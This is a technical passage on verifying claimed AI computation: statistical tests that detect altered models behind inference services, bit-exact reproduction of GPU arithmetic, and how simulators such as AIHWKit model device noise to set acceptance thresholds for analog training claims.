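$$\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)].$$

If the two models are the same, texts from different sources agree as often as texts from one source, and the expression is zero. To find out how large it gets by chance, the team computed it 1,000 times on samples that all came from the trusted copy.

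With 25 prompts, ten answers to each and a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressed weights and hidden watermarks. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. *AgentProv* (2026) applied the same kind of test to AI agents' choice of tools.

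Although a customer can send the same prompt ten times, an analog trainer makes each update only once. The verifier therefore has only one result per update to compare with the simulator's distribution, and must get its evidence from the many devices on the tile or from many updates.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, get more out of each token by removing most of the randomness first. The provider and verifier share the random seed. At each position the model gives every possible token a score, adds random noise generated from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier feeds the finished text through its own copy of the model and works out which token it would have picked. More than 98% of tokens match. Where they don't, the verifier measures how far apart the two candidates were:

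$$\delta = z(\hat{t}) - z(t^*),$$

where $z$ is a token's score including the noise, $\hat{t}$ the verifier's choice and $t^*$ the provider's. Rounding can change the choice only between nearly tied tokens, so honest mismatches usually have small gaps. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold from trusted runs.

The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested. Each number is an AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from a wrongly configured model scores higher than an honest batch. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

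| Tokens per batch | Weights cut to 4 bits | Attention memory cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

(Temperature controls how randomly tokens are chosen.) AUC somewhat overstates the test's performance because it averages over all false alarm rates, including rates too high for any verifier to accept. For 4-bit weights and 300 tokens, AUC drops from 0.999 to 0.977 when only false alarm rates below 1% are counted. With 1,000 tokens, both values are 1.000.

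A second version of the method compares activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model, and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. Activations differ measurably even when the tokens match, so they carry information about the provider's computation that the tokens mostly lack. For the same reason, an analog trainer's log of converter outputs should be far more useful to a verifier than the finished network's accuracy.

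The hardest decision was which runs to count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on several acceptable combinations of GPUs and software, which widened the range of scores accepted as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the range became so wide that the basic test missed the small change in temperature and a simulated bug that affected 1% of tokens. The test caught both when the verifier used the same setup as the provider. One legitimate implementation was so noisy that its average score was 0.06, higher than the 0.05 of the model with 4-bit weights. The team left that implementation out of the main calibration and says that users have to decide whether such differences are acceptable.

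A failed test also doesn't establish bad faith. In an audit of five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, three had scores well above the reference. Two of them used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the gap.

### Making digital results repeat exactly

The tests above allow for differences between honest results. Other researchers have tried to remove these differences so that a verifier can go back to comparing results bit for bit.

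Srivastava and colleagues used the rounding logs mentioned earlier to make training exactly reproducible on different GPUs. Both parties compute in 64-bit precision and round after each layer, typically to 32 bits. Two GPUs then nearly always get the same number. They disagree only when a result is so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds up and the other down, and then the verifier copies the trainer's logged choice. Across three types of GPU, this method produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

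The verifier needed 20 to 25 corrections per training step, fewer than one in ten million logged values. But the trainer doesn't know which values the verifier will need, so it has to log far more. For the image classifier, the smallest log took 91 megabytes per step, or about seven terabytes over the 100 passes through the data. Training also took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long.

Badash and colleagues avoid the log by working out how each type of GPU rounds. IEEE 754 covers individual additions and multiplications, but Nvidia's Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply small matrices, add many products together in ways the company has only partly documented. The team fed them numbers chosen so that their sum depends on the order of the additions and on where digits get dropped. They found that Ampere chips add the running total and the first eight products, then the other eight, while the newer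 Hopper chips add all sixteen at once. Using these rules, an ordinary processor reproduced 100,000 random matrix multiplications bit for bit. The method is slow, taking 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, and the team left whole models to future work.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, emulated a complete pass through a small language model. In one test of an attention block, a unit that such models repeat many times, all 71 million intermediate values matched. Cankaya also found that two common programs for running language models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, give identical results when rerun, without special settings. Two A100 cards rented from different cloud companies also gave identical results. The verifier has to know the type of GPU, the software versions, the weights, how the work was split between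 GPUs and the size of each batch.

The exceptions were programs that use atomic additions, which add numbers in whatever order the parallel units finish. Training uses them more often than inference does, though deterministic replacements exist. Cankaya did not test training. Some other digital chips are repeatable by design. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) describes a small AI accelerator that returns the same bits across repetitions and batch sizes.

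Exact repeatability makes spot checks very effective. If a provider misreports a fraction $p$ of its computations and the verifier checks $k$ at random, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If 0.1% of computations are misreported, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, and a single mismatch is enough to show that the record is false. A single rejection by a statistical test would be much weaker evidence, because some honest computations fail too.

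### Rounding differences and physical noise

Analog noise is far larger than rounding error. A 32-bit operation is off by at most 0.000006% of its result, while in AIHWKit's default settings the effect of one pulse varies with a standard deviation of 30%, about five million times as much. The gap is narrower for 16-bit numbers, and rounding differences can grow as they pass through a network. Cankaya found differences of 1% to 5% in a language model's internal values between two versions of Nvidia's software. A verifier who knows the software version can reproduce even those differences exactly, but cannot reproduce device noise from any such record.

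The ratio $e$ from *SciCheck* illustrates how this affects a tolerance. In the earlier example, 100 pulses move each weight by 0.100 on average, with a cycle-to-cycle spread of 0.003. For two honest runs from the same weights on the same chip, $e$ is about 0.04 with perfect readings and about 0.55 with one noisy reading of each weight at the start and end. If the second run uses another chip of the same type, $e$ is about 0.41 even with perfect readings, because the devices have different step sizes. If the verifier uses the noisy single readings and adds a 50% margin, the tolerance is 0.83, and a trainer who did only half the declared training would score about 0.69 and pass.

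Analog hardware also has no counterpart to IEEE 754. No published standard limits how much a device may change after a pulse, and the heavy-tailed steps that Dupuis and colleagues measured make any strict limit hard to justify. In Yao and colleagues' protocol, the rounding bound lets a verifier prove a result wrong without trusting anyone's calibration. An analog verifier would have only the calibrated thresholds, so it would matter more who publishes them.

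Those thresholds would also go out of date sooner. Cards of the same type compute identically, so digital calibration is needed only once for each type of GPU and software. Even so, Yao and colleagues warn that new devices or software libraries can push honest results outside the thresholds. Every analog chip is a new device in this sense, because it has its own fixed device-to-device variation and changes as it wears.

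Several features of the digital tests should still work on analog hardware. An analog verifier can commit to its thresholds before seeing any results, and choose which segments to check only after the trainer has committed to the record. It can also narrow a dispute to a single tile operation if the trainer logs the converter outputs on either side of each operation. Experience with DiFR suggests calibrating the test for one chip under known conditions where possible, since a range wide enough for every acceptable chip would let small falsehoods pass.

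The exact methods are useful too, because part of every analog training run is digital. In mixed-precision training, rounding can change the number of pulses. If the change in the buffer comes to 3.9999999 pulses on one GPU and 4.0000001 on another, the first run applies three pulses and the second four, although neither trainer cheated. So a mismatch in pulse counts is proof of a false claim only if the verifier can reproduce the digital arithmetic bit for bit. The trainer would have to keep a rounding log like Srivastava and colleagues', or use deterministic software and record its exact configuration.

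## How a simulator turns device noise into a distribution of updates

For the analog part of a run, the verifier needs to compare the claim with the distribution $P(W_1 \mid W_0, d, s)$, because there is no exact answer. AIHWKit simulates one training run at a time and adds a random number wherever the physical chip would fluctuate. It has no formula for the distribution, so the verifier estimates it by repeating the simulation with new random numbers and collecting the results.

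*Specialized Update Algorithms*, a page of the documentation for IBM's kit, says that simulating the physical system in detail isn't feasible for networks of a relevant size. The kit therefore represents only the combined effect of the noise, and one random number may stand for several physical causes.

### A noisy multiplication

Le Gallo and colleagues' equation for a noisy multiplication has three stages: the signal $v_j$ on each row, the total $u_i$ at the end of column $i$, and the column's digital output $y_i$.

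$$v_j = f_{\text{dac}}(x_j) + \sigma_{\text{inp}}\, \xi_j$$

$$u_i = \sigma_{\text{out}}\, \xi_i + \sum_j v_j\,(w_{ij} + \sigma_w \xi_{ij})$$

$$y_i = h_i + c_i\, f_{\text{adc}}(u_i)$$

Each $\xi$ is a separate random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the kit draws new ones for every multiplication. The three $\sigma$ values set the size of the noise.

An input $x_j$ passes through the digital-to-analog converter, $f_{\text{dac}}$. Input noise, $\sigma_{\text{inp}}$, then disturbs the signal on the row. All the columns receive the same disturbed signal, so this noise has no column index and makes their errors correlated. Weight noise, $\sigma_w$, represents brief fluctuations in each device. Output noise, $\sigma_{\text{out}}$, comes from the circuits at the end of the column. The analog-to-digital converter, $f_{\text{adc}}$, turns the total into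 a digital number, which the chip multiplies by a scale factor $c_i$ before adding an offset $h_i$.

Both converters follow the same rule. For a range from $-b$ to $b$ with 254 steps,

$$f(z) = \operatorname{clip}_{-b}^{\,b}\!\left(\Delta \cdot \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{z}{\Delta}\right)\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{2b}{254}.$$

With the typical settings, $\Delta$ is 0.0079 for inputs and 0.079 for outputs. By default, a given signal always rounds to the same number, but the user can make the rounding random.

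Typical input noise is zero, which leaves a simple variance for the signal that reaches the output converter:

$$\sigma_w^2 \sum_j x_j^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2.$$

When the verifier reads weights one row at a time, the sum of squared inputs is 1, and the output noise of 0.04 dominates the weight noise of 0.01. During training, many rows are active at once. With 512 inputs at half strength, the sum is 128 and the weight noise contributes 0.113, nearly three times as much as the output noise. A verifier who estimated $\sigma_w$ only from single-row readings would have trouble detecting the weight noise, which matters most in training.

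The chip can also rescale its inputs, which changes the noise in the final result. With noise management, it divides all the inputs by the largest one, performs the multiplication, and then multiplies the outputs by that largest input. If the largest input is 0.02, a disturbance of 0.12 inside the tile becomes 0.0024 in the result. With bound management, the chip halves the inputs and repeats the multiplication whenever an output exceeds the converter's range. Each halving doubles the output noise relative to the signal. According to IBM's *Source code for aihwkit.simulator.tiles.analog*, the simulated backward pass doesn't support bound management. To predict the noise in a multiplication, the verifier needs the scale factor and the number of repeats, both of which the trainer can log.

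### How far one pulse moves a weight

The kit simulates Gokmen and Vlasov's update pulse by pulse. It draws a random pulse train for every row and column and moves a weight by one step whenever pulses on its row and column coincide. The signs of the input and the error determine the direction of the step.

A response model describes how the size of a device's step changes with its weight. Let $s$ be the average step at weight zero and $b$ the device's upper limit. In the constant-step model, an upward pulse adds $s$ on average until the weight reaches the limit. In the linear-step model, it adds $s(1 - \gamma w/b)$ on average, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of the step lost at the limit. The soft-bounds model is the special case $\gamma = 1$, in which the average step is zero at the limit.

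Under soft bounds, every pulse covers the same fraction, $s/b$, of the distance that remains. Without noise, a device that starts at $w_0$ and receives $n$ upward pulses therefore reaches

$$w_n = b - (b - w_0)\left(1 - \frac{s}{b}\right)^n.$$

The table compares the models for 100 upward pulses, with the kit's default step of 0.001 and a limit of 0.6.

| Response model | Change from weight 0 | Change from weight 0.4 |
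|---|---|---|
| Constant step | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Linear step, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| Soft bounds | 0.092 | 0.031 |

With the default noise, the cycle-to-cycle spread over 100 pulses is at most 0.003, so a verifier who chose the wrong response model would reject most honest updates of devices near their limits. The kit also includes power-law and exponential curves, and users can define their own curve point by point.

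For short updates the choice matters less, because the weight hardly moves and the step size stays nearly constant. Wu, Xiao and colleagues proved that, when steps are small compared with the requested change, one can approximate the update by multiplying that change by the response at the starting weight. The relative error of this approximation goes to zero as the requested change shrinks.

To represent device-to-device variation, AIHWKit gives each device its own upward and downward step,

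$$s_{ij}^{\pm} = \Delta w_{\min}\,(1 \pm \beta_{ij} + \sigma_d\, \xi_{ij}),$$

where $\Delta w_{\min}$ is the average step for this type of device, $\sigma_d$ is the relative spread between devices and $\beta_{ij}$ makes one direction stronger than the other. The kit also draws each device's limits, with a default spread of 30%. When the average limit is 0.6, about 13% of devices cannot hold a weight of 0.4.

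A bell curve has no lower limit, so with a 30% spread, about 0.04% of devices, or about 110 on a tile of 262,144, would get a step in the wrong direction. The kit reverses the sign of these steps by default. Users can instead choose a log-normal distribution, which has no negative values.

Cycle-to-cycle variation then changes the step at every pulse. In the multiplicative version, the kit multiplies the whole step by $1 + \sigma_c \xi$, with a new $\xi$ each time, so the noise shrinks along with the step. In the additive version, the noise stays the same size wherever the weight is. For a soft-bounds device at 90% of its upper limit, the average step is $0.1s$. With $\sigma_c = 0.3$, the noise has a standard deviation of $0.03s$ in the multiplicative version and $0.3s$ in the additive version, which is large enough that 37% of upward pulses would lower the weight.

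The general linear-step and soft-bounds models have multiplicative noise by default, while the capacitor model in IBM's *aihwkit.simulator.presets.devices module* has additive noise. A verifier who knows that a device has "30% cycle-to-cycle variation" therefore also needs to know which type of noise the model uses before deciding how wide to make the acceptance region near the limits.

### The spread of one update

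Suppose the pulse trains have $L$ slots, and the row and column pulses coincide in each slot with probability $p$. Each coincidence moves the weight by $s$ on average, with a pulse-to-pulse standard deviation of $v$. Both $s$ and $v$ are nearly constant over a short update.

The number of coincidences, $K$, has a binomial distribution with mean $Lp$ and variance $Lp(1-p)$. If $K$ were known, the change in the weight would have mean $Ks$ and variance $Kv^2$. The total variance is the average of $Kv^2$ plus the variance of $Ks$, so

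$$\text{mean} = Lps, \qquad \text{variance} = Lp\,v^2 + Lp(1-p)\,s^2.$$

The first part of the variance comes from the device's uneven response and the second from the random number of pulses. In the earlier example of a requested change of 0.01 with 31 slots, their standard deviations were 0.00095 and 0.0026. The combined standard deviation is 0.0028, or 28% of the requested change.

A verifier who knows the type of device but not its individual step has to add a third term to the variance, about $(Lp)^2\tau^2$, where $\tau$ is the spread of the average step across devices. At the default settings, this term has a standard deviation of 0.003 and brings the total standard deviation to about 0.004. Doubling the number of pulses doubles this term's standard deviation but multiplies the others by only about 1.4.

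The controller chooses the pulse probabilities from the nominal step at weight zero. If a device's real step is 20% larger, its average change will be 20% larger than the trainer requested. Each update also has an upper limit, because the number of coincidences can't exceed the number of slots. Le Gallo and colleagues give 31 slots as the default, so an average device with the default step can move by at most about 0.031 per update, however large the gradient.

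The distribution of very small updates has the right mean and variance but isn't a bell curve. If the trainer requests a tenth of a step, about 90% of devices receive no pulse, and most of the others move by a whole step, ten times the requested change. The tolerance intervals and goodness-of-fit tests described earlier would need to use this lopsided distribution, or draws from the simulator, instead of a bell curve.

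### Errors that neighbouring weights share

All the devices on a row receive the same row pulses. If a row's train happens to contain too many pulses, its devices tend to move too far together, and the same is true of columns. For two devices on one row, let $a$ be the probability of a row pulse and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the probabilities of a pulse on their columns. Both devices move in the same slot with probability $a q_1 q_2$. If they were independent, this would be $a^2 q_1 q_2$. The covariance of their coincidence counts over the whole train is therefore

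$$\operatorname{Cov}(K_1, K_2) = L\,a(1-a)\,q_1 q_2.$$

If all three probabilities are 0.5, the correlation between the counts is 1/3. With the default 30% cycle-to-cycle variation, which is independent for each device, the correlation between the changes in the two weights is 0.30.

That is enough to invalidate a test that assumes independent errors. Suppose the update should move all 512 devices on a row in the same direction, and the verifier tests their average error. The standard deviation of this average is about 12 times what it would be if the errors were independent, so with a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, the test would reject about five in six honest updates.

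The shared errors can also hide false inputs. A 31-slot pulse train with a pulse probability of 0.5 has 15.5 pulses on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8, or 18% of the mean. In a single update, an input 18% larger than the trainer declared would look much like a pulse train that contained three extra pulses by chance.

Both problems disappear if the trainer declares the pulse generator's seeds and the verifier reconstructs the pulse trains. Without the seeds, the verifier can still get the right false alarm rate by comparing the claim with updates simulated in AIHWKit, which reproduces the correlations because it draws one train for each row and each column.

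### Two electrochemical memories compared

Wu and colleagues list the settings of two AIHWKit models that researchers fitted to measurements of electrochemical memory (ECRAM), one for a lithium-ion device and one for a metal-oxide device. Their weight ranges are almost identical, but the metal-oxide device has about seven times as many states (average-sized steps across the range). Its cycle-to-cycle variation is also much larger relative to its step size.

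The table applies the variance formula to a requested change of 0.02, or 1% of the range, starting from weight zero. The calculation is for a verifier who knows each device's average step. The random trains have a 0.32 probability of a coincidence in each slot, so the requested change takes 31 slots on the lithium device and about 220 on the metal-oxide one.

| | Lithium ECRAM | Metal-oxide ECRAM |
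|---|---|---|
| Weight range | −0.8276 to 1.1724 | −0.8286 to 1.1714 |
| Average step at weight zero | 0.002 | 0.000282 |
| Number of states | 1,000 | 7,089 |
| Cycle-to-cycle spread, relative to the step | 0.3 | 2 |
| Pulses for a change of 0.02 | 10 | 71 |
| Standard deviation, number of pulses known | 0.0019 (9%) | 0.0048 (24%) |
| Standard deviation, random pulse trains | 0.0055 (28%) | 0.0051 (26%) |

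When the number of pulses is known, the device with finer steps is 2.5 times noisier. The reason is clearer if the variance is written in terms of the requested change $D = Lps$ and the relative spread $r = v/s$:

$$\text{variance} = D\,s\,(r^2 + 1 - p).$$

When the number of pulses is known, the variance is just $D\,s\,r^2$. The metal-oxide device's step is about seven times smaller than the lithium device's, but its $r^2$ is 44 times larger, so its error is larger. With random pulse trains, uncertainty about the number of pulses adds a lot to the lithium device's error and little to the metal-oxide device's, which ends up slightly smaller. A log of the pulses would let the verifier narrow the tolerance by a factor of 2.9 for lithium but only 1.08 for metal oxide. Wu and colleagues' main simulations used lithium devices and deterministic pulses, the most favourable case in the table.

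In the simulated metal-oxide device, a relative spread of 2 also means that 31% of pulses intended to raise the weight lower it instead.

The starting weight also matters more for the metal-oxide device. Its upward step is 41.5% smaller at the upper weight limit than at zero, compared with 11.5% smaller for the lithium device. Starting from a weight of 0.5, the same pulses that should change the weight by 0.02 change it by about 0.0165 in the metal-oxide device and 0.0190 in the lithium one.

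In both models, the step varies by 10% from device to device. If the verifier hasn't measured each device, this variation adds a standard deviation of 0.002 for either type. That is about as large as the lithium device's own noise but less than half the metal-oxide device's, so measuring every device would help the verifier much more on a lithium chip.

The models of filamentary memristors are even noisier. In the soft-bounds version that Wu and colleagues list, the write noise that separates the apparent weight from the hidden one has a standard deviation of 56 steps, or 0.112. Starting from a weight of zero, 100 upward pulses raise the hidden weight by about 0.185. Write noise alone gives the change in apparent weight a standard deviation of 0.158, and repeated reading does not reduce it.

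### Changes between updates

Conductances also change when no pulses arrive. For a chip that only runs a finished network, AIHWKit adds slow read noise to the power-law drift introduced earlier. The size of this noise depends on the time since programming.

The kit can also apply decay and diffusion during training. Decay moves each weight a small fraction of the way towards a resting value, and diffusion adds a random amount $\rho\,\xi$. After $n$ rounds of diffusion, the accumulated error has standard deviation $\rho\sqrt{n}$. Both processes are off by default. If the user turns them on, the kit applies them once per mini-batch (the group of training examples used for one update).

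Rasch, Moreda and colleagues (2021), in *A flexible and fast PyTorch toolkit for simulating training and inference*, explain that this assumes the effects are negligible over the time it takes to process one mini-batch. Le Gallo and colleagues leave it to the user to make sure the assumption is reasonable for the material.

The larger difficulty for a verifier is that simulated decay and diffusion depend on the number of mini-batches, not on elapsed time. The capacitor model, for example, loses about a millionth of its weight per mini-batch. If the trainer paused the chip for an hour between two mini-batches, a real capacitor would leak the whole time, but the simulated one would lose only the usual millionth. The verifier would have to record the pause and add the missing decay by hand.

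### From one simulated run to a null distribution

The distribution from repeated simulations depends on which random numbers change between runs. If the verifier has measured the chip's devices, it should keep their parameters fixed and vary everything else. If it knows only the type of chip, it has to create a new simulated tile for every run.

Creating one tile with random parameters and reusing it for all the runs would compare the trainer's chip with a single simulated chip. With the default settings, a device on the simulated chip might move by 0.130 after 100 pulses, with a spread of 0.004, while the same device on an honest trainer's chip moved by 0.070. The test would therefore reject nearly every honest update.

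The kit loads the starting weights without programming noise. Le Gallo and colleagues consider this appropriate for untrained networks, whose weights are random anyway. A verifier who starts partway through training has only noisy readings of the weights, and should vary the starting weights between simulations to reflect that uncertainty.

Rasch and colleagues found that simulated analog training often takes two to five times as long as ordinary digital training. The 999 simulations in the earlier example would therefore take roughly 2,000 to 5,000 times as much computing as digital training over the same stretch, which is practical only for short, randomly chosen segments.

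### Simplifications that affect a test

AIHWKit is designed to estimate how accurate a neural network will be on analog hardware. IBM describes its device models as "abstract functional models" with adjustable parameters. They were not designed to supply the null distribution for a statistical test, which is a more demanding use.

Wu and colleagues used the lithium and metal-oxide ECRAM models to train small language models on Shakespeare's text. With eight layers, the final loss was 1.864 for lithium and 1.879 for metal oxide, compared with 1.842 for digital training. These are single runs, but they suggest that a 2.5-fold difference in the noise of individual updates can have almost no effect on the finished network. A simulator could therefore predict accuracy very well and still give a verifier acceptance regions of the wrong width.

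Accuracy studies also need far fewer simulations than verification does. Le Gallo and colleagues typically repeat an evaluation 25 times to estimate the mean and standard deviation. To set a false alarm rate of 1%, the verifier needs to know what the most extreme 1% of honest results look like, and 25 runs usually contain none of them.

Several of the kit's simplifications hardly affect average accuracy but could change those extremes.

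The simulator draws nearly all its random numbers from normal distributions. On a tile of 262,144 devices with independent errors, only about one honest update in 2,000 should then contain a residual larger than six standard deviations. Devices with the heavy-tailed steps that Dupuis and colleagues measured could produce such residuals far more often, and a verifier who relied on the simulator would treat them as evidence of a false claim. Averaging over many pulses reduces the problem, but many updates involve only a few pulses.

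To save time, the kit simulates weight noise by adding one random number to each output instead of disturbing each weight separately. The random number has the same variance that the separate disturbances would have had in total. For a single multiplication, this gives exactly the same distribution if the fluctuations are independent and normally distributed. But the kit draws new noise for every example in a mini-batch. If a real fluctuation lasts throughout a mini-batch of 64 examples, it affects all 64 outputs, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The simulator would then underestimate its contribution to the average by a factor of eight. A lasting fluctuation would also affect the forward and backward passes together, whereas the simulated noise in the two passes is independent.

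The wires of a crossbar have some resistance, so devices far from the voltage source receive less than the full voltage. Calculating this effect exactly requires solving a large system of non-linear equations. The kit instead treats each column separately, considers only the average current and solves a quadratic equation. Le Gallo and colleagues justify treating columns separately by pointing out that a program-and-verify procedure largely corrects the differences between them. Training with unverified pulses does not include this correction.

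The approximation also holds only near its default values, which are a wire resistance of 0.35 ohms between neighbouring devices and a maximum device conductance of 5 µS. The memristors that Renaudineau and colleagues used reach 100 µS. With the same wires, the ratio of wire conductance to device conductance would be 20 times smaller than the default, too small for the approximation to work.

These simplifications can make the simulated distribution too narrow or center it on the wrong value. Whether they do on a particular chip depends on how well the fitted model matches measurements of that chip's devices.

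### CrossSim and NeuroSim

In a January 2024 comparison, Le Gallo and colleagues listed three actively maintained open-source simulators: AIHWKit, CrossSim and NeuroSim. All three could estimate accuracy with noise calibrated to hardware and simulate training in which a digital processor computes the gradient. Only AIHWKit could also simulate training in which the array itself computes the gradient from coinciding pulses, but unlike NeuroSim, it did not estimate a chip's performance.

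The predicted noise can depend greatly on whether a simulator adds noise to each example's update or only after summing the mini-batch. DNN+NeuroSim, the version of NeuroSim for training deep networks, digitally sums the gradients from all the examples in a mini-batch, then converts the total into pulses and adds noise for those pulses. Rasch and colleagues argue that this dramatically underestimates the noise of a chip that applies each example's update directly to the array.

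Suppose one example calls for a weight change of +0.010 and another for −0.009. With AIHWKit's default step of 0.001, a digital processor would combine them into a single upward pulse, and the resulting change would have a standard deviation of 0.0003. A chip that updates the array after each example would instead apply about ten upward pulses and nine downward ones. With random 31-slot pulse trains, the net change would have a standard deviation of 0.0039, about 13 times as large.

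Both calculations are correct, but for different hardware. NeuroSim's approach suits a mixed-precision chip, and AIHWKit can simulate either method. A verifier who used the digital calculation for a chip with coinciding pulses would reject almost every honest update. One who used the coinciding-pulse calculation for a mixed-precision chip would have an acceptance region so wide that many false claims would pass. The test therefore has a definite null hypothesis only once the trainer and verifier agree on the simulator, its training method and the device parameters.

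## What calibration measures and how well noise models match real devices

A simulator gives the verifier the right distribution only if its parameters describe the trainer's hardware. Calibration sets those parameters by fitting the noise model to measurements of real devices. Engineers have calibrated models of many kinds of device, and several fit their data closely. But the engineers mostly wanted to predict a network's accuracy, so their work often leaves out what a verifier would need to know about a single update.

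### Fitting one device

The memristor measurement mentioned earlier, from Le Gallo and colleagues' tutorial, is the first step of a calibration. Its 200 upward pulses raise the conductance until it levels off, which gives the top of the device's range, and its 200 downward pulses give the bottom. The 100 alternating pairs then give the symmetry point, the conductance at which upward and downward pulses have equal effects on average.

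The alternating pulses find this point because the steps are unequal everywhere else. Near the top of the range an upward pulse does little and a downward pulse does a lot, so each pair lowers the conductance. Near the bottom, each pair raises it. In a soft-bounds model with $N$ average steps across the range, each pair multiplies the distance to the symmetry point by

$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{N}\right)^2.$$

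On a coarse device with 22 steps, only 2% of the distance to the symmetry point remains after 20 pairs, but with AIHWKit's default range and step size, which give 1,200 steps, 72% remains after 100 pairs. The laboratory has to match the length of the sequence to the device, or the fitted symmetry point will be wrong.

A fitting tool in the kit then adjusts the response model until its curve follows the measured one. The fitted parameters include the highest and lowest weights the device can hold, the average step at the symmetry point, and the standard deviation of that step from pulse to pulse.

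Even a perfect response model would leave some calibration error, because the measured steps are noisy. With the kit's default pulse-to-pulse spread of 30%, 200 alternating pulses determine the average step to within about 2%. The device's randomness over a 100-pulse update is 3%, so the calibration error is about two-thirds as large. The calibration error is fixed, so it doesn't average out over later updates.

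Measuring one device doesn't reveal how much devices differ, so the tutorial assumes a device-to-device variation of 10%. Measurements of other memristors suggest this can be too low. *Edge Training and Inference with Analog ReRAM Technology for Hand Gesture Recognition*, a 2025 paper, fitted a soft-bounds model separately to each of 20 devices. The number of steps across the range varied from 13 to 33, with a median of 22. If these numbers are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 24%.

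The pulse curve also describes only the memory device. The tutorial uses an arbitrary example value of 0.1 for the noise at the tile's outputs. A verifier would have to measure the converters and the wiring separately.

### The data behind larger models

Other teams have measured many more devices. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* reports measurements from a chip with one million phase-change devices. The team programmed 10,000 devices to each of 11 conductance levels and read them about 25 seconds later. They also stored an image classifier with 361,722 weights on the chip and tracked the conductances for a day.

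*All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator* (Falcone, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) measured an array of 32 memristors built from a conductive metal oxide and hafnium oxide (CMO/HfOx) and turned the results into device presets for AIHWKit. *Synaptogen* (Hennen, Brackmann and colleagues, 2024) took 512 memristors through 6,000 complete switching cycles each and built a model that generates artificial devices with similar statistics.

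| Model | Measurements | Evidence of agreement | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIHWKit tutorial | 600 pulses on one memristor | Fitted curve against the measured curve | Differences between devices |
| Phase-change | 10,000 devices at each of 11 levels; a stored network for one day | Distributions at four times, four single devices, network accuracy | Response to single training pulses |
| CMO/HfOx presets | Batches of 400 pulses in each direction, then 500 alternating pulses, on 32 devices | Fitted pulse responses and parameter distributions | Training on the array itself |
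| Synaptogen | 6,000 full cycles on each of 512 devices | Time series of 10 devices and distributions for 256, largely by eye | Response to weak, identical pulses; other chips |

The models match real devices best on averages and ordinary spreads. On the phase-change chip, the standard deviation was below 1.2 µS at every level, for conductances of up to about 25 µS. The sampling error in that standard deviation is about 0.7% with 10,000 devices per level, compared with about 13% with 32.

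The phase-change figures, though, describe devices after a program-and-verify loop has corrected most of their errors, so a verifier can't use them to determine how far one uncorrected pulse moves a device. Le Gallo and colleagues also mention that AIHWKit's phase-change model assumes all the devices finish programming at the same moment, while those on the real chip finished after different numbers of attempts and so had been drifting for different times.

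Falcone and colleagues measured uncorrected pulses. Their devices averaged 22 steps across the range, and the random variation in a step near the symmetry point was 90% of the step's average size. If that variation follows a bell curve, about 13% of pulses meant to raise the conductance lower it instead.

### Tails, defects and correlations

The verifier sets the edge of the acceptance region based on the rarest honest results, whose frequency takes far more data to measure. Estimating the frequency of a one-in-a-thousand result to within about 10% requires seeing it about 100 times, which takes about 100,000 independent observations. The 10,000 phase-change devices at one level would yield about ten such results, and a sample of 32 would usually yield none.

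Measuring more pulses on the same devices doesn't help if rare results come from a small fraction of devices. In the *Synaptogen* data, 4% of the devices shared a distinctive defect, and Hennen and colleagues gave them a separate component in the model. If an equally common defect existed among CMO/HfOx memristors, a sample of 32 devices would have a 27% chance of missing it. On the phase-change chip, the programming loop failed to bring 0.9% of the devices to their targets.

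Even a healthy device can be hard to model with a standard distribution. Hennen, Elias and colleagues (2022) recorded a million cycles of a single memristor for an earlier version of the *Synaptogen* model, described in *A High Throughput Generative Vector Autoregression Model for Stochastic Synapses*. This was enough data to show the distributions of the device's resistances and switching voltages clearly. They were lopsided, and no standard formula fitted them, including the normal and log-normal distributions. Both versions of the model therefore generate normal random numbers and reshape them to match the measurements.

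A verifier could use this method to replace AIHWKit's bell curves, but could not reuse the fitted numbers, because they come from different operating conditions. Hennen's teams drove each device from high resistance to low and back with a smoothly varying voltage. Training uses short, weak pulses that change a device's resistance by a small fraction of that range.

The same measurements show that a memristor's behaviour in one cycle depends on earlier cycles. *Variability in Resistive Memories* (Roldán, Miranda and colleagues, 2022) reports that the current through a hafnium-oxide device in its conductive state had a correlation above 0.9 from one cycle to the next. The correlation was still 0.81 over 100,000 cycles with voltage pulses.

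Such correlations make a data set less informative than its size suggests. If the correlation between consecutive cycles is 0.9 and shrinks by the same factor with each further cycle, 3,000 cycles determine the average about as precisely as 158 independent ones would. *Synaptogen* models these correlations by making each cycle depend on the previous ten.

AIHWKit, by contrast, draws independent cycle-to-cycle noise for every pulse. The errors of small training pulses may be less correlated than those of complete cycles. But if the errors of neighbouring pulses had a correlation of 0.9, the total effect of 100 pulses would vary about four times as much as AIHWKit predicts.

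Parameters can also vary together from device to device. Falcone and colleagues describe each simulated device with six parameters, split into two groups. They draw each group from its own bell-shaped distribution because the two groups appeared to be independent. With 32 devices, however, a standard test at the 5% level would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than half the time.

### A population of devices and one particular chip

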